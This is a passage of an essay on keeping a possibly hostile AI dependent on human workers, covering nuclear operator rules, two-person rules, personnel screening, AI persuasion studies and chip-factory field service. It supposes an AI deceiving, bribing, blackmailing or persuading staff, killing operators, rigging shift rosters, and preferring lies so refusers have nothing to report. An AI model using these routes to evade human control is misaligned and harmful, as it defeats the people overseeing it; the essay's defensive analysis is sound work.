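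A senior operator must be in the control room whenever a reactor is running. A licensed person must also stay at the controls of any reactor that contains fuel, even one that is shut down. A plant with a single reactor needs roughly 20 licensed operators, at about five people for each round-the-clock position.

Each license belongs to a named person at a particular plant. Under Part 55 of the regulations in eCFR, candidates must have a medical examination and pass a written exam and an operating test, part of which is usually done on a simulator of their plant's control room. The license lasts six years. To keep it active, an operator has to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, and the plant must retest its operators regularly. These requirements address some of the loss of skill that comes with supervising automation, since the simulator lets operators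 practice emergencies they may never see at work.

Only licensed operators and supervised trainees may move the controls that directly change a reactor's power. Other staff may use equipment that could affect the reactor's power only with a licensed operator's knowledge and consent. In an emergency, a senior operator can approve breaking the plant's license conditions if protecting the public requires it immediately and no permitted action would be enough.

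If an operator doesn't turn up, a plant can typically run short for up to two hours while managers find a replacement. After that it is violating its license, and the NRC can fine it up to about $372,000 per violation per day (as of 2025) or order it to shut down. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. It later fined the company $1.25 million and some of the operators personally. The plant stayed shut for about two years, and the lost output probably cost the company far more than the fine.

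### Grid operators and the power to cut off customers

The people who balance the grid also need a credential. A NERC standard requires companies to staff the control room positions that affect the grid's reliability with certified system operators, who pass an exam and renew their certificates every three years through further training. But the standard does not set the number of positions, so a company that automated one of two desks could comply with one certified operator at the other.

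Certified operators have the unusual authority to cut off customers to save the rest of the grid without first asking a manager. The blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, showed why this authority matters. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had failed without its operators noticing. Investigators concluded that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the wider blackout. They recommended protecting operators who cut demand under approved guidelines from lawsuits and from retaliation by their employers.

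An operator who is authorized to disconnect part of a city can also disconnect a data center, unless a misaligned AI has taken over the control system that carries the command.

### Why regulators wanted people there

The NRC's staffing rule followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor, but the indicator light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. According to NRC guidance, the rule is meant to keep enough licensed people on shift for normal and emergency conditions. The agency also began requiring a shift technical advisor, an engineer who helps the crew work out what has gone wrong.

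The rule keeps licensed operators on duty to diagnose problems and act in emergencies. Licensing also makes them accountable, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine individual operators or revoke their licenses, and it can't do either to a computer.

Better machines weaken the case for having people diagnose and respond to faults. If an automatic system diagnosed faults more reliably than a tired night crew, a regulator concerned only with safety should let it do so. A law meant to keep AI dependent on people would have to require operators even where removing them made the reactor safer, so it would need a different justification from the NRC's.

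### Turning a staffing rule into a chokepoint

The present rule requires a plant's owner to keep operators on duty, but it does little to make the reactor physically depend on them. If the whole crew died during a quiet shift, the reactor would probably keep producing power until a fault shut it down. The owner would be breaking the law by running it without operators, but that would not matter to an AI that had killed them.

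The law would create real dependence only if the reactor stopped without its operators. For example, a licensed person might have to press a hardwired button once a shift, and the control rods would drop if nobody did. This would be cheap, but it could cause a blackout if a storm or an epidemic kept the next crew away when people most needed electricity. A longer grace period would reduce that risk but give an AI more time to find a substitute. The law would also have to keep robots out of the control room, because a robot could press the button.

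The rule also covers too few people. An American nuclear plant employs several hundred, and the staffing table accounts for about 20 of them at a one-reactor site. Electricians, pump mechanics and refueling crews do much of the physical work that keeps the plant running from year to year, and an owner could replace many of them with machines without reducing the number of licensed operators. To keep AI dependent on people, a legislature would have to set minimum numbers for maintenance workers too.

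Finally, the required number of operators is easy to change. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to license reactor operators, but it does not say how many must be on duty. NRC regulations set that number, and the NRC can amend them or exempt a plant. A more durable law would specify the number and forbid the regulator to waive it on the grounds that the machines had become reliable.

### NuScale and the new licensing rules

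The staffing table was designed for plants with up to three large reactors, and it doesn't cover more than two reactors run from one control room. NuScale, an American company, designed a plant with twelve small reactors and a single control room. At the table's ratio of five people for every two reactors, the plant would have needed 30 people per shift.

*Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (Persensky, Szabo and colleagues, 2005) had already set out how NRC staff should judge requests to depart from the table. NuScale first proposed six licensed operators and tested crews in a simulator. In 2021 the NRC approved a plan with three and no separate shift technical advisor. It did so mainly because the reactors are designed to shut down and cool themselves after an accident without operator action.

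That was a sensible decision about accidents, but it set a precedent for other designers. A company can also ask for fewer operators after its plant has an operating license, a case covered in NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*. According to Power Magazine, NRC Chairman Ho Nieh has called exemptions in general "inefficient" and "not predictable". The agency's newer rules largely remove the need for them.

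The first of these, Part 53, is an optional licensing route for new commercial reactors. The NRC finalized it in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The staffing provisions, in eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*, divide plants into two classes. An "interaction-dependent" plant relies partly on its operators to limit the damage from an accident. The company proposes how many operators such a plant needs and must justify the number with studies of how people would do the work. A "self-reliant" plant meets the safety criteria through its design alone.

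According to the law firm Perkins Coie, self-reliant plants can use "generally licensed" operators instead of individually licensed ones. The employer trains and tests them under an NRC-approved program, and a general license covers everyone who qualifies. Someone must still be responsible for the reactor, but the government has less direct control over who does the job because it no longer licenses each person individually.

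Part 53 also lets automated systems make decisions that once required an operator's consent. According to the rule's text in eCFR, a reactor may adjust its output to match demand if a person or an automated system at the plant can immediately block an unsafe request. Software at a neighboring data center could therefore request more power, and software at the reactor could increase the output without human approval.

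### Microreactors without anyone on site

A second set of rules, Part 57, would go further. The NRC proposed it on 1 May 2026 for microreactors, which produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, and for other reactors with similarly low risks. Applicants could propose remote and autonomous operation, according to the agency's summary, *Proposed Part 57*. The rules would also adjust staffing requirements to allow smaller operator roles, and replace full-time resident inspectors with targeted inspections. One licensed operator might oversee a fleet of reactors, according to Power Magazine.

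Remote operation also conflicts with the one-way data flow that the NRC recommends for existing plants. To run reactors from another city, a company would have to open a path for commands, and hostile software might use that path too. The company could limit the danger by allowing only a shutdown command through, since a needless shutdown is usually safe.

A data center could install several autonomous microreactors, with fuel that might last for years, and run without the grid or a licensed operator on site. It would then be much less affected if grid operators or power plant crews refused to work. People would still have to make the fuel and repair the equipment, but they would be needed less often than operators who staff every shift.

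In September 2026, the NRC also proposed changes for existing plants that would "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff", according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026). That phrase concerns how people get their licenses, so the proposal may not reduce the number of staff on shift. It is part of the overhaul that President Trump ordered in May 2025.

His order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rules. In March, NRC officials said they were on target to meet it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the first major change to reactor regulations under the order became final on 22 October. It concerned test data from government reactor projects, not staffing. A month before the deadline, the microreactor rule and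 the September changes were still proposals. At the end of 2026, the 1983 table remains the standard for large reactors already running, while applicants with new designs can choose Part 53 and propose their own staffing numbers.

### People per site or people per megawatt

The relaxation looks different in the table below, which compares the number of operators with the electricity they are responsible for. The table assumes that a large reactor produces 1,100 megawatts. The first NuScale design that the NRC certified had reactors of 50 megawatts each. The microreactor fleet is hypothetical.

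| Plant | Licensed people per shift | Output (megawatts) | People per 1,000 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large reactor | 4 | 1,100 | 3.6 |
| Two large reactors, shared control room | 5 | 2,200 | 2.3 |
| Two large reactors, separate control rooms | 7 | 2,200 | 3.2 |
| Twelve NuScale reactors | 3 | 600 | 5.0 |
| Twenty 10-megawatt microreactors, one remote operator | 1 | 200 | 5.0 |

By this measure, NuScale's plant has more operators than a large reactor. The microreactor fleet does too, but none of its operators are at the reactors, so none could throw a switch there. With 100 microreactors in the fleet, the last figure would fall to 1.

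Small plants have a strong financial reason to seek exemptions from operator requirements. Suppose a site must employ 20 licensed operators at $200,000 a year each. Their pay would add about 44 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour at a large reactor that runs 95% of the time, but about $96 at a 5-megawatt microreactor, which could easily make the microreactor unprofitable.

A legislature that wanted a similar rule for data centers would also have to choose what to count. If it required ten technicians on duty at every site, a 100-megawatt data center would have one for every 10 megawatts, while a 2,000-megawatt campus would have one for every 200. The rule would cost a large company almost nothing, but AI could grow enormously while depending on hardly any more people. Cotra's worry about a workforce small enough to coerce would then apply.

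Requiring a fixed number of operators per site would also encourage companies to build fewer, larger sites. One advantage is that governments can find and disconnect large sites more easily. But companies might describe several neighboring data centers as a single site, or run them all from one control room, so the law would need to define a site carefully.

The alternative is to require staff in proportion to capacity. At one technician per 10 megawatts, the 2,000-megawatt campus would need 200 people on duty and about 1,000 on the payroll. If training took two years, a company could open new capacity only if it had started training the staff for it two years earlier. This would keep AI dependent on people as it expanded, but it would also slow growth, which AI companies would strongly resist.

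Megawatts are also an imperfect measure of AI. If chips did twice as much computing per watt every two years, each technician would be responsible for 32 times as much computing after a decade. Basing staffing on computing power instead would avoid this, but a data center that only replaced its old chips might then have to hire 32 times as many people, most of whom might have nothing to do. Legislators would probably not keep such a rule for long.

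A compromise would require a minimum crew at every site and another crew for each additional 500 megawatts. With crews of ten, the 2,000-megawatt campus would need 40 people on duty, four times as many as under the fixed rule and a fifth as many as under the proportional one. The steps would give companies a reason to build sites of exactly 500 megawatts, but inspectors could check compliance using the electricity connection and the shift roster.

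## Making sure the people themselves can be relied on

Staffing rules and drills ensure that people can do the work. A human chokepoint also depends on those people refusing to do it for a hostile AI, which could get their help in at least five ways:

- Deception: a technician carries out a forged work order without knowing who wrote it.
- Payment: an operator takes money to plug in a device, perhaps believing that a competitor is paying.
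- Blackmail: the AI discovers something a worker needs to hide, or threatens the worker's family.
- Persuasion: the AI convinces a worker that breaking a rule is right just this once.
- Sincere agreement: the worker already thinks AI should be free of human control and helps without any pressure.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The two call for different defenses. A phone call to a supervisor may expose a forged work order, but it may not help a worker who has heard a convincing argument for doing something harmful.

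The US military has faced a similar problem for decades, because a few people with access to nuclear weapons could do enormous harm. To guard against this, it makes them act in pairs and keeps checking whether each of them is fit for the job.

### Two people for one action

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to act together to perform a critical action. To launch a Minuteman missile, for example, the crew's two officers must turn their switches at the same moment, at stations too far apart for one person to reach both. Each person must also know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so someone who only follows instructions from an earpiece doesn't provide a check.

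The two-person rule makes it harder to act and easier to refuse. That suits a missile launch, but a data center's owner would have to apply it selectively. Requiring two people to restart a site lets either of them stop an AI from getting its power back, but if disconnecting the site also takes two people, the AI needs to win over only one of them to stay on.

Suppose two employees each have an independent 1% chance of being under the AI's influence. A disconnection that needs both of them would fail about 2% of the time, while one that either could carry out alone would fail 0.01% of the time. So a site should need two people to start it but only one to stop it. Any single employee could then shut the site down by mistake or out of spite, so this rule is acceptable only where a needless shutdown is safe.

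### Screening the people in the pair

A personnel reliability program continuously screens people in critical posts for trustworthiness and fitness. The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022) describes the military's version. The program covers people with access to the weapons or the launch codes, including missile crews, maintenance staff, many of the guards and the drivers who move warheads. It exempts clerks and cooks without access.

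Before starting, each person undergoes a background investigation, a drug test, a review of medical and personnel records, and an interview with the official who will certify them, normally their commander. Investigators repeat the background check every five years. Some people who handle command and control systems also face random polygraph tests. Between checks, commanders watch for changes in behavior, and everyone in the program must report their own problems and those of their colleagues.

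Officials look for debts, unexplained wealth and secrets that could expose a person to bribery or blackmail. They also look for dishonesty, crime, heavy drinking, drug use and some mental health problems. A commander can suspend someone immediately for up to three months, and can extend the suspension to at most a year in total. Permanent removal, or decertification, requires written reasons and a second official's review. It is automatic in some cases, such as drug dealing or the loss of a security clearance. The manual also forbids pairing two people whose background investigations are both unfinished.

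Civilian programs are similar. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for building the warheads, screens staff and contractors with access to nuclear explosives or certain nuclear materials. According to the department's *What Is the HRP?*, the checks include a medical assessment and an interview about the person's psychological state, with a written psychological test at least every three years. At nuclear power plants, an NRC access rule requires a background check and a psychological assessment before anyone may enter the protected areas without an escort. Lochbaum (2012) explains in *Fission Stories #108* that workers must also pass drug and alcohol tests before they start, at random afterwards, and whenever their behavior gives cause.

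### How many people the military removes

*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) collects the military's yearly decertification figures. The military decertified 5,128 of the 119,625 people in the program (4.3%) in 1975 and 1,900 of 66,510 (2.9%) in 1990. Drug use was the most common reason over the whole period, at 30% of cases, and Abrams thinks drug testing and a zero-tolerance policy from 1981 explain most of the decline.

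All of these people had passed the initial screening, so a one-time background check would have missed their problems or come before the problems began. The figures don't include unreliable people the program never found. Abrams reports that between January 1989 and January 1990, three men with ties to the Bangor submarine base in Washington state killed seven people, and a young Marine shot himself in a guard tower. The program had certified all four, and recent reviews had found nothing wrong. Navy investigators later learned that one of the killers was known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered gun and claim to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

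None of the men tried to misuse a weapon, and few of the people the military removed were disloyal. The program mostly finds people who are ill, addicted or careless. An AI's best recruit might be a sober, financially stable technician who believes that helping it is right, and credit reports and urine tests would not reveal that belief.

### The cheating at Malmstrom

The system also depends on people reporting each other, which didn't happen at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Launch officers there had to pass monthly tests, including one on handling launch orders, and between November 2011 and November 2013 some of them shared the answers. Burns (2014), in *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring*, reports that four junior officers ran most of the exchange by text message, and that one text included a photo of a classified answer.

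Investigators looked at 100 officers and cleared nine. Malmstrom had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014), so almost half had taken part in the cheating or known about it and kept quiet. If the Air Force had paired its officers at random, nearly one crew in four would have consisted of two people from that group, who would not have been much of a check on each other, at least on the tests.

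The Air Force discovered the cheating only because agents found test material on officers' phones during an unrelated drug investigation. When commanders then questioned the whole crew force, 17 more officers admitted they had known about the shared material, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. None had reported it. If each had even a 20% chance of reporting it, independent of the others, there would have been a 98% chance that at least one did. Their silence suggests that they influenced each other's decisions.

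The officers who cheated had passed some of the strictest screening in the country. Cheating on a test is much less serious than helping to launch a missile, though, and investigators found no sign of cheating at the other two missile bases. One investigator blamed a culture in which crews felt that nobody valued their work. Staff who sit beside a breaker they may never have to open could easily come to feel the same way.

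### Why one AI is harder to resist than many spies

Suppose 1,000 operators work in 500 fixed pairs, and each operator has an independent 1% chance of being compromised. About ten of them will be. A given pair fails only if both its members are, which happens once in 10,000. The chance that at least one of the 500 pairs fails is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^500 ≈ 4.9%

That is a good result for such a simple rule. If the operators worked alone, at least one would almost certainly be compromised.

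The calculation assumes that each operator is compromised independently of the others. This is roughly true when the cause is gambling debts, but false if a single AI approaches every operator, learns from each attempt and uses what works.

| Situation | Chance that a given pair fails | Chance that at least one of 500 pairs fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent 1% risks | 0.01% | 4.9% |
| The AI makes ten separate attempts on each operator, each with a 1% chance | 0.9% | 99% |
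| A compromised operator wins over an honest partner half the time | 1% | 99% |
| The AI knows who is compromised and controls the shift roster | Depends on which pairs the AI chooses | Over 99.9% |
| One lie has a 1% chance of fooling everyone, and otherwise fools nobody | 1% | 1%, but all 500 fail together |

The last row has the lowest chance of any failure, but it may be the most dangerous. The lie would be the best method for an AI that needs every site at once because any site could raise the alarm, though the other methods would work better if it needed only one site. Requiring three people instead of two wouldn't help against the lie, for the same reason that a third identical safety channel barely helps a reactor.

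Approaching so many people is also risky for the AI. If each of the roughly 990 operators who refused had only a 1% chance of reporting the approach, at least one almost certainly would. An AI would therefore have good reason to deceive operators instead, since people who don't realize they have been approached have nothing to report. The other danger is that people stay silent, as they did at Malmstrom, where those who knew something was wrong assumed it was normal.

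### What the persuasion experiments found

The 1% figure is only an illustration. Two experiments from 2026 give some idea of how persuasive AI is, but the right figure can't be worked out from either.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI systems moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

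In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a chat about something else, while talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. An employer could therefore keep any AI message about an unusual request short and enforce a delay before staff act on it. Relying on staff to spot lies would work less well, because participants were hardly any more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of its claims were false.

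The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers surveyed participants again, typically ten months later. An AI that needed a technician's cooperation for years would therefore have to keep persuading him, but the fading would offer little protection if the AI needed him only for the few minutes it takes to plug in a cable.

The second experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested slow, hidden influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 21 points.

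Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with open persuasion probably exaggerate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't make anyone read its arguments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in studies has carried over to the real world. Workplaces are less reassuring because technicians, unlike voters, may have to read whatever the maintenance system sends, and the subject an AI would try to persuade them about comes up every day.

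Neither experiment tested whether an AI could get trained staff to break a rule. The participants were volunteers who stated an opinion or gave away at most £1, with no job to lose and no colleague watching. Real staff would probably be harder to persuade by argument alone. But a hostile AI could also use money, threats, forged orders and knowledge of a person's private life, none of which was part of either experiment.

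The closest evidence is old and doesn't involve AI. In a 1966 study by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, a stranger who said he was a doctor phoned 22 hospital nurses and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug, against hospital rules. The researchers had to stop 21 of them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 prepared the dose. Both studies were small, but they suggest that trained people will break a rule for someone who sounds confident and seems to have authority, and that they are much less likely to do so when they understand the task and have someone to ask.

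### Making it easier to refuse

The simplest defense against a forged order is to check it through a channel the sender doesn't control, which is called out-of-band confirmation. Missile crews compare a code in a launch order with one on a sealed card in their safe. A power company could do the same with paper codes, or have staff call back on a separate wired phone.

Seeing a familiar face on a video call is no longer enough to confirm who gave an order. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with people who appeared to be the firm's finance chief and several colleagues. Even reliable confirmation only proves who gave the order, and a manager whom the AI has persuaded to give it will confirm it.

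Rotating staff between partners makes it harder for an AI to compromise a particular pair, but frequent rotation can backfire. If ten people in a staff of 1,000 are compromised, pairing everyone at random puts at least two of the ten together about 4% of the time. After 16 rounds of pairing, this has more likely than not happened at least once, which is enough for an AI that can wait. People who constantly change partners are also less likely to notice when one is behaving oddly. It would be better to change pairs occasionally and at random, and to draw up the roster on paper so that an AI can neither arrange the pairs nor look them up.

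Staff should also know why the rule exists. An operator who thinks a manual restart is a leftover from an old safety code has little reason to insist on it. There is some evidence that warnings about AI persuasion work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 people in which a short general warning that AI can be set up to persuade made participants less susceptible. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that showing people a chatbot's instructions to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 issues tested, while a simpler label did little. A hostile AI would not publish its instructions, so the general warning is more useful here. Employers could reinforce the warning by occasionally sending staff a false order and rewarding those who refuse.

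Refusing must also be safe for the person who refuses. Under the military's rules, a commander who loses confidence in someone's reliability must remove that person from duty. An AI that had misled the commander could use this rule to have a resisting operator removed. The second official's review offers some protection, unless that official relies on the same false reports.

The military doesn't always welcome doubt. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a trainee missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off missile duty and later discharged him. It wanted officers who would carry out a valid order without hesitation. A human chokepoint needs people who will sometimes refuse, so copying the military's screening wholesale could select the wrong staff. A law could instead protect anyone who refuses in good faith, by requiring employers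 to keep paying them while an independent panel investigates and to let them resume work if they were right or made an honest mistake. American grid operators' authority to cut off customers is a partial precedent.

None of these measures does much about workers who sincerely agree with an AI. An employer could ask applicants whether they think AI should have more freedom, but those who meant to help an AI would lie, and the question would penalize honest people for a political opinion. Two-person rules are a better answer, as long as such views remain rare and the people who hold them can't choose their partners.

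### What screening costs the staff

The paperwork is manageable. According to *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014), the Air Force's program covered more than 12,000 people in 2012 and took its bases nearly 38,000 hours. That is about three hours per person, which the Air Force still found burdensome enough to simplify the program. At the same rate, governments would need the equivalent of about 16,000 full-time staff to screen ten million workers in the AI supply chain, the low end of Cotra's guess of tens of millions.

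The greater burden falls on the people in the program. They agree to let officials review their medical, mental health, police and credit records, and must tell their commander about a pending divorce. Some may avoid seeing a doctor for fear of losing their post, which would make them less reliable. At the 1990 removal rate of about 3%, a program of ten million would take about 300,000 people a year off their jobs. The military can reassign people it removes, but a lineworker at a small utility might be out of work.

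Screening files create a risk of their own, because anyone who obtains a record of workers' debts, affairs and illnesses can use it to choose whom to bribe or blackmail. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. A program to screen the workers that an AI depends on would have to keep its files off any network the AI could reach, and could not safely use AI to read them.

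Screening could be narrower than this. Cotra is concerned that a small workforce is easier to coerce, which is a reason to spread the work over many people. Most of them would then need less scrutiny, since no two of them could do much harm on their own. Governments could reserve full screening for the few who can restart a large site or change its controls.

Labor law would still make it harder to ensure that workers are reliable. American law bars most private employers from giving polygraph tests, and disability law limits what they may ask about a worker's health. Many governments restrict strikes in essential services and would be tempted to do so here. But the law would have to protect workers who stop work because they suspect an AI, even if it forbids strikes over pay. Courts would sometimes struggle to tell the two apart, especially when workers also fear losing their jobs to the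 AI.

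## Technicians who keep chip factories and data centers running

Nuclear plants keep operators on duty because the law requires it. Chip factories depend on outside engineers because their machines are so complex that the manufacturer has to keep working on them after the sale. The manufacturer's own engineers install, maintain and repair the machines at the customer's site, which is called field service. Data centers rely on technicians whose work is usually simpler. Field service engineers and data center technicians are already human chokepoints, though nobody set them up as safeguards.

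### Installing an EUV machine

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. The first commercial machine of its newest type, High NA, reached Intel in Oregon in more than 250 crates, which filled 43 freight containers and 20 trucks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever*, installing it would take 250 ASML and Intel engineers about six months, which is up to 125 person-years of work.

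ASML's *EXE System Install Engineer*, a job advert, and a similar one reposted on Jobijoba describe the work in roughly this order:

1. Crews move the modules into the clean room, unpack them and fit them together.
2. Engineers switch on the power, check how everything works and track down faults.
3. A specialist team aligns the light source with the scanner, the part that prints the wafer.
4. Engineers calibrate the whole system.
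5. The machine has to pass its acceptance tests before ASML's support team takes over.

According to Bits&Chips' *Intel begins acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*, those tests for the High NA model intended for mass production include printing 175 wafers an hour and lining up successive layers to within 0.7 nanometers, about the width of three silicon atoms. Nobody can bolt parts together that accurately, so engineers measure the assembled machine's errors and correct for them in software. ASML writes that software, which its *Strategic report* for 2025 describes as indispensable for printing the ever-smaller features in advanced chips.

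### Mirrors, tin and fault reports

In the latest commercial version of the light source, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 60,000 times a second. Each droplet explodes into plasma that gives off EUV light, and a large mirror called the collector gathers the light. The collector gets dirty and the droplet generator wears out, so somebody has to replace them.

ASML has made this work quicker and less frequent. On older models, engineers had to take a big part of the scanner apart to change the collector, according to an account of a 2019 factory visit on EUV Litho. A modular design with new access doors cut the job from 48 hours to 8–10, according to AnandTech's *EUV wafers processed and Twinscan machine uptime*, while ASML put it at under eight. WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019) reports that the droplet generator lasted around 100 hours in 2014 and over 1,000 in 2019. A machine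 running nonstop would have needed a new one about every four days in 2014 and about every six weeks in 2019.

ASML made these changes to increase output. Such changes can also reduce the need for technicians without any robots, because a part that lasts ten times as long needs a tenth as many service visits.

Fault diagnosis is harder to cut back. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes the work of Edison Alameda, a support engineer in Arizona. He starts his day by reading what happened overnight. When a machine stops, first-line engineers work on it in the clean room while he studies its data remotely and plans the next step. He specializes in the parts that position the wafer and the pattern, and his colleagues know other modules. They solve about 95% of problems locally and take the rest to ASML's regional support network.

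The other 5% would matter a great deal to a factory that had lost ASML's help. If a machine had one serious fault a week, its local team would go about 20 weeks, on average, before meeting one it could not fix. The team might still solve the problem by trial and error, but the machine would stand idle while it tried.

The table gives a rough idea of what each job depends on.

| Job | Work by hand | ASML's software or data | ASML's parts | Unwritten knowledge |
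|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | A lot | Little | The machine itself | Some |
| Calibration | Some | Essential | Few | Some |
| Changing the collector | A lot | For checks afterwards | Essential | Little |
| Refilling the tin | A little | Little | Few | Little |
| Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault | Often | Essential | Sometimes | Essential |

Parts may be the hardest of these to do without. ASML stores spares near its customers and meets more than 99% of requests within 24 hours, according to ASML's *Customer support*. But it buys about 80% of its materials and components from suppliers, and some 900 companies supply what goes into its products. Without those suppliers, an AI that knew everything ASML's engineers know would still run out of parts such as mirrors once the local spares were used up.

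### Ten thousand engineers

Around 10,000 of ASML's more than 44,000 employees work in customer support. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, according to Heise's *Lithography systems*. That was a quarter of the company's €32.7 billion in sales. ASML's finance chief explains in *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* that service and upgrade revenue grew mainly because customers own and use more machines. Applied Materials, an American company whose machines deposit and etch the layers of a chip, earned a similar share from services in its 2025 financial year, about $6.4 billion of its $28.4 billion in revenue. Both companies' service figures include more than repairs.

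ASML has about 700 staff in Arizona, including hundreds of engineers who work inside the region's chip factories (Arizona Commerce Authority, 2025). Intel and TSMC own the most advanced of those factories, so each probably has a hundred or more ASML engineers on site, not counting engineers from other toolmakers.

ASML's engineers are a tiny workforce compared with the tens of millions of people who, by Cotra's guess, sustain today's AI. If they all refused to work, they could hold back advanced chipmaking everywhere. But they share one employer, one knowledge base and one support system, so a single false instruction could reach all of them. ASML also teaches its customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain the machines, so its own engineers are not the only people who can do the work.

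### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The blogger dnhkng argues in *The Silicon Leash* that an AI that seized the chip factories by force would lose the knowledge in their workers' heads. Staff might know that one machine runs slightly hot and adjust for it without ever writing this down. His main evidence is the gap between TSMC and Samsung, which buy the same ASML machines and have comparable research budgets. By his figures, over 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometer chips worked in 2025, compared with around 50% of Samsung's.

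The comparison shows that good equipment doesn't guarantee good results, but Samsung still makes working chips. A factory with a 50% yield needs 1.8 times as many wafers as one with a 90% yield to produce the same number of chips. An AI with yields that low would grow more slowly and waste a lot of silicon, which is a much weaker restraint than being unable to make chips at all.

Newcomers also seem to learn much of the work within a few years if experienced colleagues help them. TSMC trained the engineers for its Arizona factory in Taiwan for 12–18 months, dnhkng notes. In 2024 the head of its American business said that early yields there were about four percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan, according to Bloomberg. At ASML, 52% of employees have worked there for less than five years, and installers can expect to move to another job after three.

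dnhkng's argument is about experts who refuse to help. It has less force if an AI learns from them beforehand, while everyone is still cooperating. ASML has invested €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral. Its chatbots already help engineers search the company's knowledge base, and it is developing AI agents that look for the root causes of faults. This is the kind of commercial training Cotra expects to overcome the problem. For now, ASML says that EUV machines still rely heavily on human expertise and that its engineers check the AI's conclusions.

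New machine models also give technicians new things to learn. Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end* reports that High NA machines still break down or need maintenance too often for mass production, and that ASML is applying what it learned on earlier EUV machines to fix this. But if AI designed the machines, it might understand a new model before any technician did.

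Manufacturers can lose knowledge too. ASML introduced its PAS 5500 machines in the early 1990s and wants to keep them running until at least 2035, but the engineers who knew them best are retiring. For about ten years the company has been recovering documents, reverse engineering parts and redesigning old electronics. Skilled people can recover lost knowledge this way, although ASML, as the original manufacturer, had its own records and suppliers to work with.

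The person doing the physical work need not be the expert. When the pandemic stopped travel in 2020, ASML's specialists guided engineers at distant factories through augmented-reality headsets. ASML's *Augmented reality to the rescue during the coronavirus pandemic* says that virtual reality cannot replace real experience. But if an AI took the specialist's place, the result would be Lee's scenario of workers with cameras and earpieces, in the industry where he expects expertise to matter most.

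### When the engineers left China

The nearest thing to an experiment in removing field service from chip factories began in October 2022, when the US government barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license. American toolmakers withdrew engineers from YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers.

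Many people expected it to do more damage than it did. In December 2022, after the US had also put YMTC on a trade blacklist, the research firm TrendForce predicted that the company might leave the advanced flash-memory market by 2024. But in early 2025, the analysis firm TechInsights found YMTC memory with 294 layers; the company's best chips in 2022 had 232 active layers. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, made a 7-nanometer processor for a Huawei phone that went on sale in August 2023, and a more advanced processor by the end of 2025.

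Chinese factories found several ways around the rule. ASML's engineers from other countries could keep visiting. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that chipmakers had also upgraded older ASML machines with parts from secondary markets. The same month, Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. It produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

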